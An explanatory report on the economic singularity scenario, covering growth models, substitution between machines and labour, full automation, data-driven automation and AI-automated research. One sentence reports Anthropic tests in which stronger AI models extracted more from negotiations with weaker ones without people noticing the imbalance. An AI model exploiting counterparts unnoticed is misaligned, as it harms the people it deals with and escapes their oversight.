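# The economic singularity scenario: AGI, explosive growth, jobs and investment

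## What an economic singularity would be

An economic singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) lifts economic growth far above every rate on record and keeps it accelerating. The Industrial Revolution raised world output growth from near zero to a little over 2 per cent a year. In an economic singularity, growth would pass 20 per cent a year, while workers' share of total income would fall towards zero.

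The scenario starts with AI that can do nearly all the work people now do for pay. Many writers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they disagree on whether the term covers physical work as well as desk work. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. Once machines can do the work, firms use them in place of people, and output stops depending on the number of workers. This step matters because a country can build more machines but not more workers. Owners then put part of each year's output into extra machines and part into research, which AI now also carries out, so the next year's machines are both more numerous and better. Output grows faster, which leaves more to reinvest and speeds up growth again. Workers supply a shrinking share of the inputs to production and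 receive a shrinking share of the income.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus uses aircraft crews to show why the last worker matters so much (*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, 2017). Cutting a crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none, as with a drone, makes that figure infinite. If even one essential task still needs people, the economy as a whole never reaches the equivalent of zero pilots. Economists call such a task a bottleneck, meaning something that AI cannot cheaply supply and without which output cannot grow much.

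### Two meanings of one phrase

Nordhaus uses "singularity" for a change in growth, with a working threshold of the moment when the economy's growth rate crosses 20 per cent a year. The writer Calum Chace uses "economic singularity" for the point at which machines can do every paid task more cheaply, better and faster than people, so that most people have no job. The two ideas often appear together, as they do in the chain above, but either could happen without the other.

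Nordhaus ran a simulation in which the number of workers stays fixed, computing equipment improves by 10 per cent a year, and machines substitute fairly easily for labour. Growth changes little for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. The owners of capital end up with almost all the income, yet in year 80 wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, because total income is growing much faster than labour's share is shrinking. Workers in this model become extremely well paid, and they all keep their jobs because Nordhaus assumes a fixed workforce.

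Conversely, machines could do all the work without growth accelerating. Suppose each 100 dollars' worth of machinery produces 35 dollars' worth of goods a year. If the owners reinvest a fifth of that, 7 dollars, and 5 dollars' worth of machinery wears out, the stock of machines grows by 2 per cent a year. Output grows at the same rate indefinitely, no faster than it does today. The example is a little artificial, since machines that can do all work could presumably also do research and improve themselves. But the acceleration would then come from that added ability, not from joblessness alone. Nordhaus notes that several economists had already modelled economies full of robots, including one in which young workers' welfare fell, and that none of those models produced a singularity.

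In this report the phrase has Nordhaus's meaning unless the text states otherwise.

Peter McCrory, chief economist of the AI developer Anthropic, offered a third way of dividing the subject at a Harvard forum on 23 September 2026, which The Harvard Crimson covered in *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). According to the Chinese-language account by 赵, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (2026), McCrory described three singularities. A software singularity is AI repeatedly improving itself. An economic singularity is automation that breaks the usual growth arithmetic and raises the question of whether an economy can grow without limit in finite time. The Coasean singularity is named after Ronald Coase, the economist who explained firms by the cost of using markets, which includes finding a supplier, haggling and writing the contract. If AI agents do all that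 for next to nothing, the boundary between what a company does itself and what it buys could shift a lot.

Any of these can also happen without the others. Software could improve very quickly while factories, farms and building sites held output back. Easier bargaining could reorganise companies without changing the growth rate much, and it could still change who gets what. McCrory reported that in Anthropic's tests stronger models got more out of negotiations with weaker ones, and that people did not notice the imbalance.

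### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In 1958 Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential Singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still.

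Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both computer science and economics, was an early dissenter. He wrote in the same year that computers would within his own time be able to do anything a man can do, but he expected productivity to keep rising without any great acceleration. Nordhaus thinks these two beliefs are hard to reconcile, and that machines able to do everything would very probably speed up growth.

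The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea, Vinge with an essay in 1993 and Kurzweil with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Kurzweil also made an economic forecast. In a 2001 essay he argued that the economy could safely grow faster than 3.5 per cent a year, the rate that policymakers then treated as the safe maximum. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that American growth from 2002 to 2024 beat 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil later answered that official output figures miss most of the value of free digital services. He may be right, but an economic singularity is a claim about measured output, so benefits that the figures miss cannot count towards one.

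Growth economists had meanwhile built models in which growth leads to infinite values in finite time. In 1993 Michael Kremer modelled the very long run of human history, over which larger populations had coincided with faster growth. In his model, population and productivity become infinite at a finite date. Models in which research builds on its own results could do the same. Nordhaus describes these cases as curiosities that empirical economists did not take seriously, partly because productivity growth was not accelerating. AI gave economists a reason to reconsider them. Nordhaus circulated a first draft of his paper in 2015, and a leading journal published the final version in 2021. Shortly after that first draft, Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* which kinds of automation would produce a singularity.

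People also use the word more loosely. Jack Clark of Anthropic told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026 that the world should prepare for very rapid change. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Clark based this on AI having begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. The claim is about what AI can do and doesn't address how fast the economy will grow.

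### The economics in brief

Five concepts carry most of the argument. The first is the **production function**, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common version is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is a year's output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings, computers), $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much capital matters. Aghion and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as the share of tasks that machines have taken over from people.

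**Diminishing returns** means that each extra unit of one input adds less output if the other inputs stay the same. In the formula above, one more machine adds

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial K} = \alpha\,\frac{Y}{K}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.4, quadrupling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 74 per cent, and one more machine then adds less than half as much as it did before. Eventually all investment goes into replacing machines that wear out, and growth from this source stops. Ordinary economies keep growing only because technology improves and the workforce grows. If $\alpha$ reached 1, diminishing returns would disappear and output would no longer depend on labour.

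**Total factor productivity**, or TFP, is the growth in output that more capital and more labour do not explain. Writing $g$ for growth rates,

$$g_A = g_Y - \alpha\,g_K - (1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

If output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 and hours worked by 1, and $\alpha$ is again 0.4, TFP growth is 0.8 per cent. Economists use TFP as a proxy for technology, but because it is calculated as a leftover, it also includes measurement errors. Labour productivity, a simpler measure, is output per hour worked.

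The **labour share** is the fraction of all income that workers receive:

$$s_L = \frac{wL}{Y}$$

where $w$ is the wage. The capital share is the rest. In the United States the split is roughly 60 to 40. A falling labour share is easy to mistake for falling pay, so a worked case is useful. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive set of scenarios from September 2026, the most extreme case has output in 2030 about 32 per cent above its path without AI, while the labour share drops from 60 to about 45 per cent. Forty-five per cent of 132 is 59 and a bit. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway, and practically the whole gain goes to owners of capital.

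The last concept, the **elasticity of substitution**, decides more than any of the others. It measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change:

$$\sigma = \frac{\%\ \text{change in } K/L}{\%\ \text{change in } w/r}$$

with $r$ standing for the cost of using a machine for a year. Suppose labour starts with 60 per cent of income, and wages then double relative to the cost of machines. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, firms find it hard to do without people. They increase machines per worker by only 41 per cent, and the labour share goes up, to 68 per cent. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, as in the production function above, machines per worker double and the labour share stays put. And if $\sigma$ is 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation, machines per worker rise 2.4-fold and the labour share falls to 56 per cent.

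If $\sigma$ is above 1, the input that is getting cheaper makes up a growing share of the economy, whereas if it is below 1, the scarce input does, and growth falls back towards the growth rate of that input. Nordhaus bases his whole analysis on this distinction. With $\sigma$ above 1, steadily improving computers eventually make growth accelerate. With $\sigma$ below 1, even spectacular improvements in computing end up mattering very little, because consumers still need things like food that computers cannot produce.

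These numbers mean little until one knows which two things are substituting for each other. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's scenarios, uses an elasticity of 0.5 between different tasks but lets machines replace people perfectly within a single task. A related measure, the price elasticity of demand, also has a threshold at 1. At that value, when the price of computing halves, customers buy twice as much and spend the same as before. The Australian economist Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, observes that demand for computing has stayed so close to this balance for decades that information technology's share of the economy has hardly moved. Quiggin expects AI to take over the economy if super-intelligent agents arrive. Otherwise, he expects a few fields, such as coding and mathematics,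 to change radically and much else to carry on.

### Fast, explosive and infinite

People who debate the scenario often misunderstand each other because "very fast growth" can refer to a wide range of growth rates. Doubling times make the differences easier to grasp.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times as large |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times |
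| 20% | 3.8 years | 6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches growth of 15 per cent a year by 2030, which would be without precedent for a rich country but would not be a singularity. Anthropic gives the doubling time as 4.5 years, but at a steady 15 per cent it would be about 5. Korinek and colleagues state that their model cannot generate a singularity because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

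Explosive growth means growth of about 30 per cent a year or more, whether or not the rate keeps rising. An economy that settled at 35 per cent for a century would have explosive growth but no singularity. If growth instead went from 2 per cent to 4 to 8 and kept rising, the economy might be on its way to a singularity long before growth reached 30 per cent.

A strict singularity is the mathematical extreme, in which output in the model becomes infinite on a particular date. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In their "Type I", growth rises without limit but stays finite at every moment. In their reading, Vinge seems to have meant Type II and Kurzweil, who put the date around 2045, Type I. An economic singularity in Nordhaus's sense could take either form. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, survey standard models and find that these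 allow both kinds of explosion, a one-off rise to a higher steady growth rate, and even AI that lowers growth.

### How a formula reaches infinity on a date

Ordinary compound growth never reaches infinity, however high the rate. A singularity requires the growth rate itself to rise quickly enough as the economy gets larger.

Suppose the growth rate rises with the square root of output, so that an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. If growth starts at 2 per cent, output quadruples in 50 years and growth reaches 4 per cent. The next quadrupling takes only 25 years, because the economy is growing twice as fast throughout, and it leaves growth at 8 per cent. The one after that takes 12.5 years, then 6.25, and so on. The infinite series 50 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... adds up to exactly 100, so output becomes infinite after 100 years.

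The general rule is short. If the growth rate starts at $g_0$ and rises with output to the power $\varepsilon$, infinity arrives after

$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon\, g_0}$$

The square root is a power of one half, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and growth that starts at 2 per cent a year reaches the singularity in 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. Growth that starts at 15 per cent takes about 13 years. These times depend heavily on the exponent, which nobody can measure well for a whole economy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the 100 years become 500, and if it is zero, growth does not accelerate and there is no singularity.

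Almost all of the acceleration also comes near the end. In the 100-year example, growth does not cross Nordhaus's 20 per cent threshold until year 90, or reach 30 per cent until year 93. Over the first 50 years it rises only from 2 per cent to 4, which people at the time could reasonably attribute to good policy.

Growth can keep accelerating without output ever becoming infinite, a possibility that is often overlooked. Modellers usually assume that growth depends on some power of the current level of output, and under that assumption anything faster than steady compound growth reaches infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that under other assumptions growth accelerates for ever while output stays finite. For example, if an economy starts out growing at 2 per cent a year and the rate rises by 2 percentage points each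 time output doubles, the doublings take about 35 years, then 17, then 12, then 9. The second doubling takes one half as long as the first, the third one third as long, and so on. These fractions add up without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. After a century this economy is about 750 times its original size and growing at 20 per cent a year. The square-root economy, which also began at 2 per cent, has reached infinity by then.

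Ord doubts that any researcher in the field believes output would actually become infinite. A real economy runs on finite matter and energy, and factories take time to build, but the formula leaves out these constraints. In the 100-year example, output is 10,000 times its starting level at the end of year 99, then grows without limit over the next twelve months. Something the modeller left out must change the path of growth long before output becomes infinite. Physicists treat infinities in their equations as signs that a theory no longer applies. Chan and colleagues likewise treat "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their model of self-improving software fails, not as a prediction. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes their equations as its starting point.

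In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia, and it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, shows that the curve tracked the real population until the 1990s, three decades beyond the data von Foerster had. Then it failed badly. It predicted that population would be doubling every five years by 2016, which did not happen. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, points out that the original paper expected social, biological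 or ecological limits to slow population growth.

Von Foerster could not have predicted from his curve when it would stop working, and economists cannot predict this from the growth formulas either. But a model that must fail before year 100 might still hold until year 95, when output in the square-root example would be 400 times its starting level. Ord argues that such a curve can hold for only a short time and still be accurate over an enormous range of sizes. Economists who dismiss the infinity therefore still have to explain what would stop the acceleration, and how early.

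## How replacing workers with machines could remove the limit on growth

Because of diminishing returns, saving makes a country richer but cannot keep it growing. Robert Solow's model from the 1950s shows where growth stops. Firms produce with machines and a fixed number of workers. Households save a fraction $s$ of output, which pays for new machines, and a fraction $\delta$ of the existing machines wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows at the rate

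$$g_K = \frac{s}{K/Y} - \delta$$

The capital-output ratio, $K/Y$, is the value of machinery and buildings divided by yearly output. Suppose it is 3, households save 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. New investment adds 6.7 per cent to the capital stock and wear removes 5 per cent, so the stock grows by 1.7 per cent. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, output grows by only about 0.7 per cent, so the capital-output ratio rises. When it reaches 4, all saving goes into replacing worn-out capital, and saving at this rate can raise output no further. Output by then is 21 per cent above its starting level.

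Saving more raises the level at which output stops growing, but growth still ends. If households save 40 per cent instead of 20, the ratio can climb to 8, and output levels off 59 per cent higher.

Rich economies kept growing despite this limit because technology made workers more effective, by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution according to Trammell and Korinek, so in effect the workforce grew along with the stock of machines. AI could overcome the limit in a different way, by having machines supply the labour.

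### When machines are good substitutes

To see what changes, replace the earlier production function with one that allows any elasticity of substitution $\sigma$:

$$Y = \left[a K^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The weight $a$ measures how much machines matter, and the units are such that machines, labour and output all start at 1. Dividing by $K$ gives output per machine:

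$$\frac{Y}{K} = \left[a + (1-a)\left(\frac{L}{K}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

If the number of machines grows while the workforce stays fixed, $L/K$ shrinks towards zero. When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so output per machine falls towards zero and total output approaches a ceiling. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $a$ at 0.4, even an infinite number of machines would produce only 1.67 times the original output. When $\sigma$ is above 1, $\rho$ is positive and the term for workers shrinks towards zero. Output per machine then falls only as far as $a^{1/\rho}$, so total output can grow without limit as machines are added.

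That floor can be very low, though. With $\sigma$ at 2, it is 16 per cent of the starting level. In an economy that began with a capital-output ratio of 3, a dollar of machinery would eventually produce about 5 cents a year. Households would save 1 cent of that, too little to replace the 5 cents' worth of machinery that wore out, so growth would still end. In this formula, an elasticity above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for machines to sustain growth by themselves.

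Better machines raise the floor. If they improve by 10 per cent a year, as in Nordhaus's simulation, the floor rises at the same rate. With $\sigma$ at 2 and the same saving and wear, machines could sustain growth without workers after about 16 years. With $\sigma$ at 1.25, Nordhaus's value, it would take about 45 years, which suggests why growth in his simulation changed so little for decades. Once machines can sustain growth on their own, growth keeps rising.

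### Full automation

In the extreme case machines can do everything that people do, including the physical work in mines, on building sites and in the factories that make the machines. Output is then

$$Y = qK + BL$$

where $q$ is what one unit of machinery produces in a year and $B$ is what one worker produces. As machines multiply, the workers' part becomes negligible and output is simply proportional to capital. Twice as many machines produce twice as much. Since $q$ is the inverse of the capital-output ratio, growth is

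$$g_Y = s\,q - \delta = \frac{s}{K/Y} - \delta$$

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses this formula for a fully automated economy. Its right-hand side is the same as that of Solow's equation for machines. In Solow's model, however, the capital-output ratio rises until growth stops, while here it stays constant, so growth can continue indefinitely.

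How fast it goes is another matter. With 5 per cent of machinery wearing out each year, the formula gives:

| Capital-output ratio | Growth if saving is 20% | Growth if saving is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 75% |

At a ratio of 3 and saving of 20 per cent, growth is 1.7 per cent a year, close to the 2 per cent in the earlier example, where machines do all the work but growth does not accelerate. If the ratio falls to 1, the same economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Under full automation, the growth rate depends on how fast machines can make more machines and how much of their output goes into making them.

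Nobody has measured $q$ for a fully automated economy. Latham-Proença reports having no credible estimate covering the robots, data centres, power systems and mines involved, and instead adopts 18 per cent growth from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Korinek and Suh assume that the capital-output ratio is 2, that 10 per cent of capital wears out each year, and that households respond to very high returns by investing 56 per cent of output. If households invested only 20 per cent, the same economy would not grow. Latham-Proença acknowledges this and notes that investing 25 per cent could also support 18 per cent growth if machines were nearly twice as productive and lasted longer.

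*The AI industrial explosion*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses industrial data to estimate how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself. It starts from American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and adds the equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. It then replaces workers with robots and computing, assuming that a robot body costs 30,000 dollars, and calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. After allowances for poorer ores, a costlier power supply and the time needed to build factories, the economy doubles in 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the plants run. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time in the post's illustration is 1.2 to 2.2 years. A doubling time of 2.2 years means growth of nearly 40 per cent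 a year, with no technical progress beyond the automation itself.

These rates are so much higher than 1.7 per cent partly because the economy in the calculation makes mostly machinery, metals and other capital goods, runs its plants for longer hours, and saves far more than today's economy does. The author estimates that the shift to such an economy would take several years. The calculation also assumes that capable robots exist, and a table with 398 rows can hide a scarce input inside a larger industry. When a reader suggested chip-making as an example, the author was sceptical but had not checked in detail. The estimate makes it hard to argue that a fully automated economy must grow slowly because factories cannot be built fast enough, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast the present economy would grow in the first years after AGI.

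This kind of growth can start even if machines replace people in only part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build machines unaided but consumer goods still need workers. If the stock of machines grows by 15 per cent a year and $\alpha$ in the consumer industries is 0.4, consumption grows by 6 per cent a year and workers keep their share of income in those industries. The result requires an elasticity of exactly 1 in those industries, so Trammell and Korinek treat it as a technical possibility and set it aside.

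Robots also do not have to get cheaper. Suppose a robot that does one person's work costs 300,000 dollars and never improves. While workers have little equipment, an employer gains more by buying ordinary tools. But ordinary growth raises both equipment per worker and wages, and in Trammell and Korinek's model the robot becomes the better purchase once equipment per worker passes 200,000 dollars (again with $\alpha$ at 0.4). They conclude that if machines able to do all work can be built, whatever they cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. This conclusion is about the very long run and does not include a date.

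### Constant, accelerating or infinite

Trammell and Korinek published the current version of their review in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. Their classification depends mainly on which activities machines take over and on whether the machines keep improving. Simplified, and leaving out wages, it looks like this:

| What machines take over | Further conditions | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
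| Production | Machines do not improve | Constant |
| Production | Machines improve at a steady rate | Rises for ever, but stays finite |
| Production | Technology improves at a steady rate, and land keeps a fixed share of income | Constant, but far higher than before |
| Research only | Depends on how strongly discoveries speed up further discoveries | Anything from little change to infinite output on a finite date |
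| Production and research | Nearly all cases | Infinite output on a finite date |

If machines improve steadily, the growth rate itself grows at a compound rate. With a capital-output ratio of 1, saving of 20 per cent, and machines that become 2 per cent more productive every year, the stock of machines grows by 15 per cent a year at first, 35 per cent after 35 years and 75 per cent after 70. This would be an economic singularity, but not a strict one.

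Land changes the result because nobody can manufacture more of it. It takes over the part that labour plays in Solow's model, and without better technology growth would end again. With better technology, long-run growth is

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\bar{\alpha}}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the share of income that goes to everything machines can replace or reproduce. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today. If automation raises $\bar{\alpha}$ from 33 to 95 per cent, technology growing by 1 per cent a year produces 20 per cent growth instead of 1.5. So a small fixed factor prevents endless acceleration in this model but still allows growth far beyond anything on record.

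Output reaches infinity in nearly all cases once machines do both production and research, because more machines then also make technology improve faster. The effect of automating research alone depends on quantities that are hard to measure, which the next section covers.

### A strict singularity from data

Machines might also improve without researchers. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which all activity produces data that AI learns from. Each task is done by a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. Data about a task make machines better at it, though each further batch helps less. Better machines take over more tasks and produce more, which generates more data.

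If the stock of machines is fixed, this loop is weak. Automation may start quickly, but the share of tasks left to people declines very slowly after that, and growth stays finite. If machines accumulate but data do not, machines never get better and growth also stays finite. Farboodi and colleagues prove that when both accumulate, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This holds even when extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly.

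The growth formula shows why. Each time the economy doubles, the amount of data roughly doubles too. Suppose this raises output per machine, $q$, by only 7 per cent. Ignoring wear, each doubling then takes nearly 7 per cent less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes only about 15 times as long as the first. If the first takes five years, output becomes infinite after about 75 years. The square-root economy also reached infinite output through ever-shorter doublings, but faster.

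Unlike Nordhaus's result, Farboodi and colleagues' result does not require an elasticity of substitution above 1 between tasks. Machines and workers may depend on each other at any given moment, but data keep shifting tasks from workers to machines, and a machine can completely replace a person on each task. In the end, this replacement matters more than the dependence between tasks.

The model's weak point is its assumption that more data always raise output per machine, even if by diminishing amounts. If output per machine could rise only to some maximum, growth would level off at the rate the formula gives for that maximum. Growth could still be very fast, but there would be no singularity in the strict sense. Machines would also eventually have to learn every task in the economy from the data, including tasks for which little is recorded now.

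### Who pays for the machines

So far the saving rate has been a single number, but much of the money for new machines may come from the people whom the machines replace. If automation cuts workers' incomes, it also cuts their saving, and it could run short of funds before it is complete. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could do without workers' savings. They call this point "breakaway". An economy reaches it when

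$$s_K Y_K + s_\Lambda Y_\Lambda \;\geq\; I$$

The left side is saving out of the income from ordinary capital, $Y_K$, and from "artificial labour", $Y_\Lambda$, meaning AI and robots that work like people but that investors can own and multiply. $I$ is the investment needed to maintain the whole system and automate further tasks at a required pace.

In a hypothetical economy with output of 100, workers receive 60 and save 5 per cent of it, while owners receive 40 and save 35 per cent, or 14. The automation programme costs 16, so it still needs 2 from workers' saving. If further automation raises the owners' share to 55 per cent but reduces output to 95, their saving rises to about 18, and they can pay for the programme alone even though the economy has shrunk. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in their model when the artificial workers are less productive than the people they displace.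 Breakaway lasts only if owners' saving keeps up with the cost of automating whatever remains.

Breakaway concerns where the saving comes from, not how quickly machines can copy themselves, so Edhan and Hellman distinguish financial from technological self-sufficiency. An economy could pay for all its own automation and still grow slowly. The model also takes the saving rates and the required pace of automation as given, so it can't be used to judge how close any real economy is to breakaway. But it does include a force that the simple formula leaves out. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. If that continued to hold, a shift of income towards owners would raise the overall saving rate and growth.

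### What is known about the elasticity

Nordhaus made an elasticity above 1 the first test of whether a singularity is approaching, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists it first among the indicators it takes from him. The elasticity is hard to measure. Nordhaus found that the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States was close to 1, and he could not reliably distinguish it from 1. For information capital, such as computers and software, the evidence pointed to a value above 1, although the value for the equipment part may have fallen below 1 since 2000.

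Trammell and Korinek more firmly put today's value at 1 or lower, relying on a 2022 review of the evidence by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues. They describe this as the consensus, although Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman argued that the value already exceeds 1. Individual studies still disagree. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts a study by Karabarbounis and Neiman, which found a value above 1, with one by Oberfield and Raval, which found one below 1, and attributes much of the variation in estimates to differences in method. Most of this evidence is consistent with an economy in which adding machines still requires more workers, or more effective ones.

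It is less clear what the estimates imply for AGI. "Capital" in these studies includes warehouses, lorries and servers alike, so according to *AI and jobs*, the economy-wide figure doesn't show how easily a firm could replace its staff with AI. More fundamentally, Nordhaus himself points out that steam engines and electric motors multiplied what a worker could do, whereas AGI would replace the intelligence that made the worker necessary.

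In the task-based model in Trammell and Korinek's review, machines and people are interchangeable in every task that machines have mastered, but the tasks depend on one another. As long as some tasks need people and capital is plentiful, the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. It becomes infinite when machines master the last task. An economist who measured it shortly before then would find nothing unusual. So although a low elasticity today is good evidence that machines are not yet general substitutes for labour, it is poor evidence that they never will be.

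For the same reason, believers in a singularity have no measurement to cite and have to argue from what they expect machines to be able to do. Economists who need an elasticity for today's AI mostly try several values. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing countries, reports that no direct estimates for AI exist for Latin America and runs its model with elasticities from 0.8 to 1.6.

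## How AI that does research could make growth accelerate

Full automation of production can make growth fast, but the rate stays constant unless the machines keep getting better. Machines improve mostly because people do research, so the case for acceleration depends on what happens when AI takes over that work. Economists describe research with an **idea production function**, which Charles Jones gave its standard form in 1995:

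$$\dot{A} = \theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, or loosely the stock of ideas, and $\dot{A}$ is how much researchers add to it in a year. $R$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much the pace of discovery rises with the number of researchers. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, doubling the number raises the pace by only 41 per cent, because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\phi$ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier on balance, for example by providing better instruments. If it is negative, they make new ones harder on balance, because the easy ideas have been used up.

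A positive $\phi$ does not by itself keep growth going. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology:

$$g_A = \frac{\theta\,R^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

As long as $\phi$ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth requires research effort to rise just fast enough to compensate, so that $\lambda g_R = (1-\phi)g_A$. Rearranged, this gives the return to research:

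$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, research effort has to grow by 4 per cent a year for technology to grow by 2 per cent. This ratio is useful because economists can observe both growth rates, whereas $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are hard to estimate separately.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors collected the main evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth had not risen with it. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, was halving about every 13 years.

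If $\lambda$ is 1, their figures imply a $\phi$ of about 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the whole economy. The return to research is then roughly 5 for chips and only a third for the economy. So even in chip-making, where research has been unusually productive, keeping progress at a constant rate required more researchers every year. A country that relies on people for its research can't keep adding researchers indefinitely.

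### When better software means more researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, and that the developer has a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to the level of software technology, $R = cA$, and the formula becomes

$$\dot{A} = \theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda+\phi}, \qquad g_A = \theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda+\phi-1}$$

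Growth accelerates if $\lambda + \phi$ is greater than 1, or equivalently, if the return to research is greater than 1. A feedback loop alone does not guarantee acceleration, since most technologies have one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips, which run better chip-design tools.

Small differences in $\phi$ can have large effects on growth. If $\lambda = 1$, the growth rate changes in proportion to $A^{\phi}$. After a 32-fold improvement in software, the growth rate has doubled if $\phi$ is 0.2, because $32^{0.2} = 2$, and halved if $\phi$ is −0.2. The table adds dates by assuming that software efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research, the rate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses for recent progress.

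| $\phi$ (with $\lambda = 1$) | Growth rate after a 32-fold improvement | Time to get there | Improvement after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Doubled | 2.3 years | Infinite, after 4.5 years |
| 0 | Unchanged | 3.2 years | 59,000-fold |
| −0.2 | Halved | 4.5 years | 330-fold |

By the time the developer with $\phi = 0.2$ reaches infinity, the one with $\phi = -0.2$ has improved its software 32-fold, which is still very fast by ordinary standards. A fading software loop could transform the AI industry for several years before anyone noticed the slowdown.

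Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts $r$ above 1. Other estimates lie close to 1, on both sides. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares central values of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, most of them with ranges that include 1. Such estimates probably overstate $r$ if they count only researchers, because some of the progress came from the laboratories' fast-growing supply of chips.

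Tadepalli also objects to counting AI researchers as if they were interchangeable. The simple formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides progress into efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing does on tasks AI can already perform) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can perform). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest of the research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow. For the acceleration to last, both must improve fast enough.

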